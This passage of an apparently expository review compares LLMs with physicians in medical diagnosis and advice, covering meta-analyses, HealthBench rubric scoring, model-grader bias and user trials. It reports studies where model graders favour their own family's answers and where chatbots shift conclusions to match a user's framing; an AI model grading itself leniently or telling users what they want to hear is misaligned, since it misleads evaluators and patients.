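|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 | 0.93 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 | 0.007 |

The models did significantly worse than experts. Their results against physicians overall and against non-experts are easy to misread as ties. Physicians overall were almost ten points ahead, and the data are compatible with a lead of 22 points. The non-experts' lead was close to zero, but its confidence interval is so wide that an equivalence test would succeed only with a margin of more than 13 points.

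The comparison is also partly indirect. Takita and colleagues report that Mistral 7B, a small model, performed significantly worse than experts. But the only study that tested it included no physicians, so the experts must have come from other studies and diagnosed other cases. The analysis adjusted for specialty and type of task, but it could not fully account for differences in difficulty between case collections.

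Takita and colleagues also seem to have left out some physicians. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists physicians' scores for six studies that Takita and colleagues record as having no comparison group. One is titled "Comparative evaluation of diagnostic accuracy between Google Bard and physicians". In four of the six, the physicians named the correct main diagnosis more often than the model, by 24 to 46 percentage points. Including the missing scores would probably have widened the physicians' lead.

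Three other weaknesses apply to the pooled result:

- Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the sets of cases were small or because nobody outside the companies knew whether the cases were in the training data. Restricting the comparison to low-risk studies changed little (p = 0.069 for physicians overall).
- A statistical check suggested publication bias, which means that studies with certain results were more likely to be published.
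- Most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, as *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out, so the analysis could not separate weak models from badly instructed ones.

Shan and colleagues' review covers 30 studies with 4,762 cases, 19 LLMs and at least 193 clinicians. Clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the studies and LLMs in 10. (The paper gives 20 out of 30 as 33.7%, but it is 66.7%.) A meta-analysis of the 18 studies that reported how often the main diagnosis was right also favored clinicians. The results varied widely, with an I² of 77%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce.

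Shan and colleagues found that clinicians outperformed LLMs, even though the review's method favored the models. When a study tested several LLMs, the review recorded only the best one. The highest of several scores is partly luck, and a hospital choosing a model would not know in advance which one would score highest.

This review also shows the limits of vote counting. The models' ten wins include a score of 50.4 against 50.3 on eye cases and one of 70.3% against 46.8% on chest radiology. In two others, the model led on one measure and the clinicians on another.

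The two reviews agree that experienced clinicians were better at diagnosis, but they are not independent evidence. At least ten studies appear in both.

### Ranking people among the models

*Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers examination questions and diagnosis. It includes 168 studies published up to October 2024, with 35,896 questions and 3,063 clinical cases. It uses network meta-analysis, which links studies that tested different models. For example, if one study compares GPT-4 with Bard and another compares Bard with doctors, together they give an indirect comparison of GPT-4 with doctors.

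The result is a ranking score on each task for each model and for "people". A score of 1 means certain to rank first, and 0 means certain to rank last.

| Task | Studies | People | GPT-4 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | 105 | 0.62 | 0.81 | GPT-4o (0.92) |
| Open-ended questions | 34 | 0.61 | 0.87 | GPT-4 |
| Single most likely diagnosis | 19 | 0.90 | 0.69 | People |
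| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 7 | 0.71 | 0.63 | People |
| Correct diagnosis among the top five | 7 | 0.62 | 0.81 | Claude 3 Opus (0.97) |
| Triage and classification | 7 | 0.49 | 0.62 | Gemini (0.96) |

These scores show the ranking but not the size of the gaps between places, and some of the rankings look fragile. For the single most likely diagnosis, Ada Health and WebMD, two symptom checkers that patients use online, ranked second and third, ahead of GPT-4. In orthopedics, Google's Bard ranked first, although it scored only 0.44 across all exam-style questions. Bard scored 100% on 120 orthopedic questions in one of the included studies, which may explain its first place in orthopedics.

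The "people" group also mixes medical students, used in at least one study, with residents and practicing doctors. Wang and colleagues excluded studies that tested only one LLM, so a careful comparison of GPT-4 alone with specialists would be left out. For exam-style questions, the direct and indirect evidence disagreed significantly in two comparisons, people versus Bing and people versus Perplexity.

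Takita and colleagues and Shan and colleagues both used PROBAST, a tool designed for prediction models, and rated 76% and 67% of their studies, respectively, as having a high risk of bias. Another review used a different tool and rated no study as high risk. The share of high-risk studies in a review therefore depends partly on which tool the reviewers chose.

### Why diagnosis and question answering should not be pooled

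GPT-4 does better than people on exam-style questions but worse when the task is to name one diagnosis, so an average over both tasks would not describe performance on either. Suppose that models were ten points ahead on examinations and ten points behind on diagnosis. With 105 examination studies and 19 diagnosis studies, a simple average over studies would put the models about seven points ahead. That figure would badly mislead a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, and it would change if researchers published more studies of one kind.

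The scores also aren't directly comparable. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions and almost nothing on free-text cases, and there is no sensible way to average an accuracy of 52% with a rating of 4.4 out of 5.

Even within diagnosis, the comparison depends on how answers are scored. In one of the eye studies that Shan and colleagues list, the model named the right diagnosis first in 59.6% of cases, and ophthalmology residents did so in 60.6%. When any diagnosis on a short list counted, the model scored 76% and the residents 65.4%. A model can easily list plausible diagnoses, which helps a doctor who has overlooked one, but someone still has to decide which is correct.

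The amount of information provided also affects how LLMs compare with physicians. Takita and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs did significantly worse than physicians when given detailed information from patients' records. Most of the cases in the pooled studies were shorter and tidier than such records.

### What the studies leave out

Reviewers can only compare studies that describe their methods. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) recorded what was reported in 137 studies of chatbot health advice, all found by October 2023. It did not rate the studies' quality because no validated tool existed for this kind of research.

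Only 54 studies (39.4%) gave the date when the researchers queried the chatbot. In 89 (65.0%), the investigators judged the quality of the answers without reference to any source, and only 21 (15.3%) judged them against clinical guidelines. Of the 135 studies of ChatGPT, 76 did not report whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

Huo and other researchers then developed a checklist called the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in August 2025 in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). The team drew up candidate items from the 137 studies, and 531 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors and patients, voted on them in two rounds. A panel of 48 then settled the final list of 12 items with 39 subitems. The table compares some of these with what the earlier studies reported.

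| CHART item | Earlier studies that reported it (of 137) |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 1 in full |
| Date of the queries | 54 (39.4%) |
| Full prompts | 93 (67.9%) |
| Full chatbot answers | 65 (47.4%) |
| Number of evaluators | 97 (70.8%) |
| Whether evaluators were blinded | 16 (11.7%) |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 3 (2.2%) |

The model version and query date matter most when comparing two studies, because without them it is unclear what the researchers tested. The reference standard, which determines what "accurate" means, matters next, as does blinding, especially when the raters are specialists.

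The full answers are probably more valuable than they seem. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so researchers cannot use it to repeat early studies of those models. But if a study published its answers, another team can still rate them with new raters or against a stricter standard. Other teams cannot do this for more than half of the 137 studies.

*Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns*, a study of chatbots' answers about the side effects of head and neck cancer treatment, shows the checklist in use. The paper gives the models' release dates, the days in June 2025 when two examiners entered the questions, the German cities they worked from, and their use of a web browser. It also states that the examiners were not blinded to which LLM they were using. CHART doesn't stop researchers from leaving out a safeguard, but it makes the omission visible. The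 CHART Collaborative stresses that the checklist guides reporting and does not measure quality, so a poorly designed study can satisfy every item.

CHART requires authors to name their comparator when they state their aims, but when the comparator is physicians, no item covers how many answered, how senior they were, how much time they had, whether they could look things up, or how long their answers were. Each of these has changed the result in at least some of the studies of surgery and dementia care, so researchers who include physicians should still report them. Randomized trials and studies that follow patients over time are outside the checklist's scope and have their own reporting guidelines.

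### How old the models are

Systematic reviews take a long time to produce, and the models they cover are old. The studies Takita and colleagues reviewed mostly tested GPT-4 (54 studies) and GPT-3.5 (40), and the newest models dated from mid-2024. The studies Shan and colleagues reviewed also relied mainly on GPT-4 (20 of 30) and GPT-3.5 (14). Wang and colleagues' search ended in October 2024. Jacobs and colleagues searched as late as June 2025, but 13 of their 20 studies had appeared by the end of 2024. In their paper, published on the last day of 2025, they name Claude 2.1 and GPT-4, which was then almost three years old, as examples of newer LLMs.

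A systematic review appears long after the models it covers were tested. Researchers query a model, spend months on ratings and peer review, and publish. Systematic reviewers then search for the paper, extract its data and go through peer review themselves. In 2026, Majchrowicz and colleagues noted that few studies had yet compared GPT-5 directly with practicing physicians.

The 15.8-point lead of expert physicians in diagnosis therefore applies to the models of 2023 and early 2024. It may already have been shrinking, because in Takita and colleagues' data GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were significantly worse than experts, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were not. But only two to four studies tested each of those three, so there may have been too little data to detect a difference.

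## Newer models against physicians with time and web access

In many of the studies so far, physicians answered from memory, between other duties or out loud. In 2026 OpenAI let physicians take as long as they liked and search the internet, and its newest model still scored higher. But OpenAI had built the test, chosen the tasks and supplied the model that graded the answers. In a study published the same year in *Science*, which used physicians as graders and included real emergency patients, an OpenAI model scored higher at diagnosis than two experienced doctors. The systematic reviews had found experts well ahead of earlier models on that task.

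### How a rubric works

A rubric is a weighted list of specific points that earn or lose an answer marks. Physicians write a separate rubric for each question, and a grader checks the answer against one point at a time. In the largest tests the grader is an LLM, called a model grader, because physicians could not realistically check tens of thousands of points for every new model.

Suppose a patient writes that she had a sleeve gastrectomy three weeks ago and has been vomiting since yesterday. This invented rubric scores two replies:

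| Point | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get medical care today | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks about fever, abdominal pain or a racing heart | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Warns about dehydration | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions the risk of vitamin B1 deficiency | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which surgeons usually tell these patients to avoid | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total** | **20 available** | **13** | **12** |

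OpenAI's tests divide the points earned by the total of the positive points (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). The short reply therefore scores 13/20, or 65%, and the long one 60%. Without the bad advice about ibuprofen, the long reply would have scored 100%. If the penalty for that advice had been three points instead of eight, the long reply would still have won, by 85% to 65%. A rubric is more explicit than a Likert scale, but the result still depends on how heavily its writers penalize a dangerous mistake.

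### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 health conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades it using rubrics. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions.

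There are also two smaller sets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that most models handled badly, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only the points that at least two physicians had validated. A chart from OpenAI gives these scores out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

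GPT-5 scores 35 points higher than GPT-4o on the full test but only seven points higher on the consensus criteria. Those criteria may cover basics that almost every model gets right, which would be another ceiling effect. Much of the improvement may also have been on criteria that only one physician had asked for.

OpenAI compared the models with physicians who wrote replies on their own and with physicians who could see and edit the models' replies. With the September 2024 models, the unaided physicians scored lowest, and physicians who edited the models' replies improved them. With o3 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, editing no longer raised the score, and both models outscored the unaided physicians.

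The physicians may have found things to correct even though they didn't raise the score. For example, cutting a paragraph that the patient doesn't need might improve a reply but lose rubric points.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, along with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical literature. OpenAI selected the test's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model. The tasks cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research.

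TechTarget quotes OpenAI as saying that the physicians in the comparison answered tasks in their own specialty with "unbounded time and web access". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores.

| Who answered | Score out of 100 | Points ahead of the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | 15.3 |
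| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 0.1 |
| **Physicians** | **43.7** | |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

A score of 43.7 means that the physicians' answers earned less than half of the available points, not that more than half of their advice was wrong. A correct answer can easily score that low if it omits several of the items that earn points.

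GPT-5.4 on its own scored 4.4 points higher than the physicians, but this lead may not be statistically significant. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system's score on the 525 tasks. If the GPT-5.4 and physician scores have the same standard error and are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3.3 points, and the lead would not be significant. The clinician product's 15.3-point lead would easily be significant.

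Gemini 3.1 Pro and the physicians were 0.1 points apart. Under the same assumptions, that result would support equivalence only if the margin were set at about 5.5 points or more.

The clinician product is arguably the better comparison for physicians with web access, because it can look things up too. The Decoder cautions that nobody knows how much of its 11-point lead over plain GPT-5.4 comes from the clinical features and how much from OpenAI's test design.

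Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, which runs several specialized agents on Google's Gemini models and gives them 14 medical tools, scored 62.7 with OpenAI's grader. This also suggests that search and other tools help a lot. But the researchers work for TietAI, whose software they used, and they refined the system over many versions using the same 525 tasks, adding specialist agents for the fields where its scores had the most room to improve. It would probably do less well on new tasks.

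They also found that a commonly used testing program gives the model only the last message of a conversation, although the clinician asks a follow-up question in 115 of the 525 tasks. A model might receive "give me a table" without the earlier messages that explain what the table is about. Including the whole conversation raised the system's score by five or six points, more than GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians.

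### Length adjustment and scores from autumn 2026

When most points in a rubric are positive, each extra sentence in an answer is another chance to earn points. Grading by a model can therefore favor long answers, as human raters may have in the Reddit study. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length by lowering the scores of long answers before averaging.

If the adjustment subtracted two points out of 100 for every 500 characters over a set limit, an answer 1,500 characters over would lose six points. The extra text would have to add more than six points to raise the score. A penalty that is too small still rewards padding, while one that is too large can reward a model for leaving out a useful warning.

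*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) reports an independent run of HealthBench Professional on 22 models in the autumn of 2026. Each model answered each task eight times, and GPT-5.4 graded the length-adjusted answers, as in OpenAI's version. The paper combines the results with those of four other tests. It gives scores by type of task for its ten highest-ranked models, but no overall score for HealthBench Professional.

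| Type of task | Median of ten models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *By activity* | | |
| Healthcare services and management | 78.5 | 91.2 |
| Clinical assessment and diagnosis | 59.1 | 67.7 |
| Research and teaching | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Treatment planning and implementation | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| *By main skill* | | |
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
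| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on every activity, so its overall score must be at least 17.7 points above the physicians' 43.7. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 14 points ahead of them and Gemini 4 Argon at least ten. But Qwen3.8 Max, also a recent model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored below 43.7 in all six medical specialties that the collaboration reports separately.

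No physicians took part in the autumn test, so these leads are valid only if the two sets of scores are comparable. OpenAI has also made the tasks public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The pattern across tasks resembles the one in bariatric surgery. All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making, and higher on assessment and diagnosis than on treatment. They also scored higher in internal medicine than in surgery (medians of 58.2 and 51.5). Some categories are small, however, and only 32 of the 1,034 tasks across all five tests in the project were mainly about patient communication.

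Before adjustment for length, Claude Opus 5.5 earned a larger share of the points for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had the higher adjusted score in every specialty. The length adjustment would explain this if Claude's answers were longer, although GPT-6 Astra also did better on some other kinds of points, such as asking for missing information.

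The collaboration left the original HealthBench out of its rankings because eight quite different models scored too close together on it. A year and a half after its release, the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones well.

### Can an OpenAI model grade fairly?

OpenAI built both tests and used its own models as graders. A grader might give higher scores to the style of a model from the same developer, or miss that model's errors because it makes the same ones. OpenAI responded in 2025 that GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' grades about as often as physicians' grades matched one another's.

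Independent evidence partly supports this. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs answer 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Physicians and nine LLMs then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge it.

On 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.69. Each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine with an average kappa of 0.71. The other eight model graders had kappas from 0.33 to 0.62.

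The researchers also checked whether models favored their own answers when grading, by comparing each model's marks with those that models from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five models did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, models also favored answers from another model in the same family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

A bias that large in GPT-5.4's grading could account for its entire 4.4-point lead over the physicians, but not for the three-point lead of Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different developer. Only the largest of these biases could account for the clinician product's 15.3-point lead. Cruz and Rey-Blanco saw a smaller difference of the same kind, as their Gemini-based system scored 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it and 62.7 when GPT-5.4 did.

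The German results may overstate the problem for HealthBench because Philipp and colleagues mostly used small, fast models on their lowest reasoning settings, and the graders judged whole answers. A grader's preferences have less influence on a narrow rubric point, such as whether a reply tells the patient to get care today.

Model graders also rarely decline to judge an answer. Seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and two never did. The typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A grader that always gives a verdict will sometimes be guessing, and its scores will not show which verdicts are guesses.

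For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. In an evaluation of 3,500 responses, a separate panel of physicians rated the replies of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, higher than the physicians' replies. The panel also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed.

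This answers the objection about model graders, but OpenAI still ran the study and chose the conversations. Its announcement does not mention hiding the source of the replies from the panel, and specialists in earlier studies could often recognize a chatbot's writing.

### The dispute over clinical AI tools

Reviewers raised the same objections to a study that compared AI systems with one another. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools made for clinicians, on 500 licensing-exam questions and 500 HealthBench conversations. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, along with the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies (*Peer Review File*).

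One reviewer called the original design circular, because OpenAI had developed HealthBench, GPT-4.1 (the only grader) and GPT-5 (one of the best-scoring models). The reviewer also objected that the questions were public, so the models might have seen them in training. Another complaint was that the researchers queried the clinical tools by hand in a web browser but used programming interfaces for the general models. Hidden instructions and length limits in the browser versions could have affected the answers.

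The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different developers. They also added 100 questions, never made public, that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. The researchers still had to query the systems differently because the clinical tools had no public programming interface.

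The table combines the physicians' scores with the HealthBench results in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| System | HealthBench, three model graders | Hospital questions, physicians (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

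The general models scored higher than the clinical tools both on HealthBench and in the physicians' ratings, and all twelve physicians ranked them that way. But GPT-5.2 led Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench, which OpenAI developed, and trailed it slightly when physicians scored the hospital questions. This is consistent with HealthBench favoring OpenAI's models, although the questions also differed. HealthBench may therefore be more reliable for detecting large gaps than for ranking the leading models.

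The physicians agreed little in their ratings of individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20), so their average ratings are much more trustworthy than any single rating. After the revision, the same reviewer still argued that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement.

The companies objected more strongly. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had sought access to its system to build a competing product. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as required. UpToDate criticized the study's small sample and lack of a rigorous reference standard. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company had helped design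 the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that such ratings favor general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. Having physicians grade the answers instead of a model does not remove this advantage.

### Hard tasks and chat-style answers

OpenAI deliberately made HealthBench Professional difficult for its own models. The Decoder reports that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. In about a third of the tasks, physicians tried to expose the models' weaknesses.

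This selection probably favored the physicians. The specialist who tied with GPT-4 on the eye examination, for example, would have been far ahead on a test made only of the nine questions that all four models got wrong. GPT-5.4's lead over physicians might therefore be larger than 4.4 points on everyday tasks. The selection could also favor other developers' models over OpenAI's, since those models may have different weaknesses.

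However, some tasks probably looked hard only because the model gave a poor answer by chance the first time. Its score on those tasks will tend to rise when it tries again, even if the model has not improved. The selection also means that 48.1 does not describe how well GPT-5.4 handles a typical question from a clinician.

Doctors do not normally write chat-style answers, which OpenAI acknowledged as another limitation of the original HealthBench. A specialist asked by a colleague about a drug interaction might reply in two sentences and expect a call if anything was unclear. That reply would lose points under a rubric that rewards explanations, caveats and next steps. Unlimited time doesn't solve this, because a physician who thinks two sentences are enough has no reason to write more.

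A fairer comparison might show physicians the kinds of points graders look for, or test whether the colleague made the right decision after reading the answer. Before launching the clinician product, OpenAI asked physicians to judge it in their own work. They rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4% would be about 28 responses if each conversation contributed one, but OpenAI didn't compare the product with physicians, so it isn't clear whether that rate is better or worse than for a colleague's advice.

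### Diagnosis in the emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in text before they answer. Most of the paper's six experiments test diagnosis, and physicians rather than models scored the answers. *Science* published the final version on April 30, 2026, without "superhuman" in the title.

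Five of the experiments used written cases. On 143 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and ranked it first in 52% of cases. It did about as well on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) as on earlier ones (79.8%, p = 0.59), which suggests that it was not simply recalling the answers.

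The most quoted result comes from five cases about what to do next for a patient. In the first version of the paper, o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use the internet and medical references. In the published version, the model's score was 89%. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians 74%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

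The remaining experiment used the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model, here o1, and two attending physicians each suggested diagnoses from the same written records at three stages, from arrival to hospital admission. Two other attendings scored the suggestions without knowing their source. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a list, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked much better than in the rheumatology study.

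The table shows how many of the 76 patients in the *Science* version received the correct diagnosis or one very close to it, calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Hospital admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, when the records contained little information, o1 gave the right answer for nine more patients than the better physician did. By admission, its lead was only two. With so few patients, even the triage lead is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 27 percentage points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, though a paired comparison might narrow it.

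These figures also do not show that the model and the physicians were equivalent at admission, although allenlimd argues in the Substack post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that they do. The 90% interval for the two-patient lead runs from about −8 to 13 points, so an equivalence test would fail even with a ten-point margin.

The same critic makes a stronger argument that the rubrics reward ordering too many tests. One question in the five management cases offers points for 22 items in the workup of a patient who is losing weight, and deducts none for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".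 When unnecessary tests carry no penalty, a physician who orders only the tests that matter cannot score as high. HealthBench's rubrics at least allow negative points.

The critic also points out that the model's lead was small or not significant where long lists helped less, as on the six unpublished cases. But six cases are too few to rule out a real difference, and the 95% interval for the model's lead on them extended to 40.9 points. In most of the written experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier studies with different graders. If those graders were stricter, that could explain some of the gap, though probably not all of a 55-point gap.

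Other researchers praised the study but questioned the claim that AI had beaten emergency doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage patients in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that all 76 patients came from one elite hospital, and that the researchers had not analyzed which kinds of patient the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older patients, for example, the average would not show it.

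The model also had only text to work with. An emergency doctor normally sees how ill a patient looks, examines them and reads the scans, so the physicians in the study lacked much of their usual information. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

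o1 is now an old model, and current models may well diagnose better than it did. It scored 41.8 on HealthBench, while GPT-5 scored 67.2. But emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. Brodeur and colleagues did not test o1 on those decisions in their emergency department experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept.

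## From better answers to better decisions

In the emergency department experiment, Brodeur and colleagues scored the diagnoses that o1 suggested, but nobody acted on them. A good answer only helps a patient if someone uses it well. Other researchers have given people an LLM and measured their decisions. Those decisions usually improved much less than would be expected from the model's own score, and sometimes didn't improve at all.

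### Members of the public with a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group had no AI. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran et al., 2026) summarizes the results.

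The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers gave them the details directly. People who used the models identified it in less than 34.5% of scenarios and did no better than the control group.

Participants left out important details, and the models often did not ask for them. The models also often named the correct condition during the conversation, but participants did not include it in their final decision.

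Sivanathan and colleagues illustrate the first problem with the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot does not ask, and suggests routine follow-up. A doctor would normally ask how quickly the pain came on.

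They also describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Models rarely flagged that they had too little information to decide, doing so in 5.2% of cases when they had the complete history and 13.8% when they had only a fifth of it.

The Oxford participants worked from scenarios, and someone actually in pain might describe the problem better or worse. But the trial shows that a model's score on complete descriptions can be a very poor predictor of how much it will help people who have to describe the problem themselves.

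### How patients word their questions

A patient's wording can also change a model's conclusion. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in opposite ways, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" The models had the same evidence both times, so their conclusions should have matched.

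The researchers used another LLM to classify each answer's conclusion. When they asked the same positively worded question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positively and one negatively worded version, agreement fell to 72.0%.

The effect was larger in four-message conversations, in which the person mentioned a friend's experience, asked the model to confirm a conclusion, and then thanked it for its advice. In these conversations, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. The gap usually grew as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.1 was one of two exceptions. Using plain rather than technical language made no significant difference.

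A drop of four points is modest. The 76.2% figure may be more worrying, because it means the same question led to a different conclusion almost a quarter of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the LLM that judged the answers, and three of the eight models were small and unlikely to be used by many patients. But Yun and colleagues chose the evidence for the models. A chatbot that searches the web might find different pages for a hopeful question and a worried one, which could make the effect larger.

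Most head-to-head studies use one wording per question, so they cannot detect this problem.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Doctors might get more out of a model because they know which details matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in late 2023 with 50 American physicians (26 attendings and 24 residents). Each had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

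Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group the physician was in.

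The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

The 90% interval runs from about −3 to 7 points, so an equivalence test with a five-point margin would fail. But a gain as large as eight points, which the researchers designed the study to detect, looks unlikely.

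The comparison with GPT-4 alone also favored the model because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians had no training in how to use it. Sixteen of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group used LLMs less than once a month, and five of those had never used one.

The same thing happened in OpenAI's original HealthBench comparison, in which physicians who edited the newer models' replies did not improve the scores.

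### Accepting wrong answers

A physician can ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and gives an answer with the passages it used. Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, generated the answers.

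Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians were more likely to resist CORA's wrong answers when they thought none of the sources supported them. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

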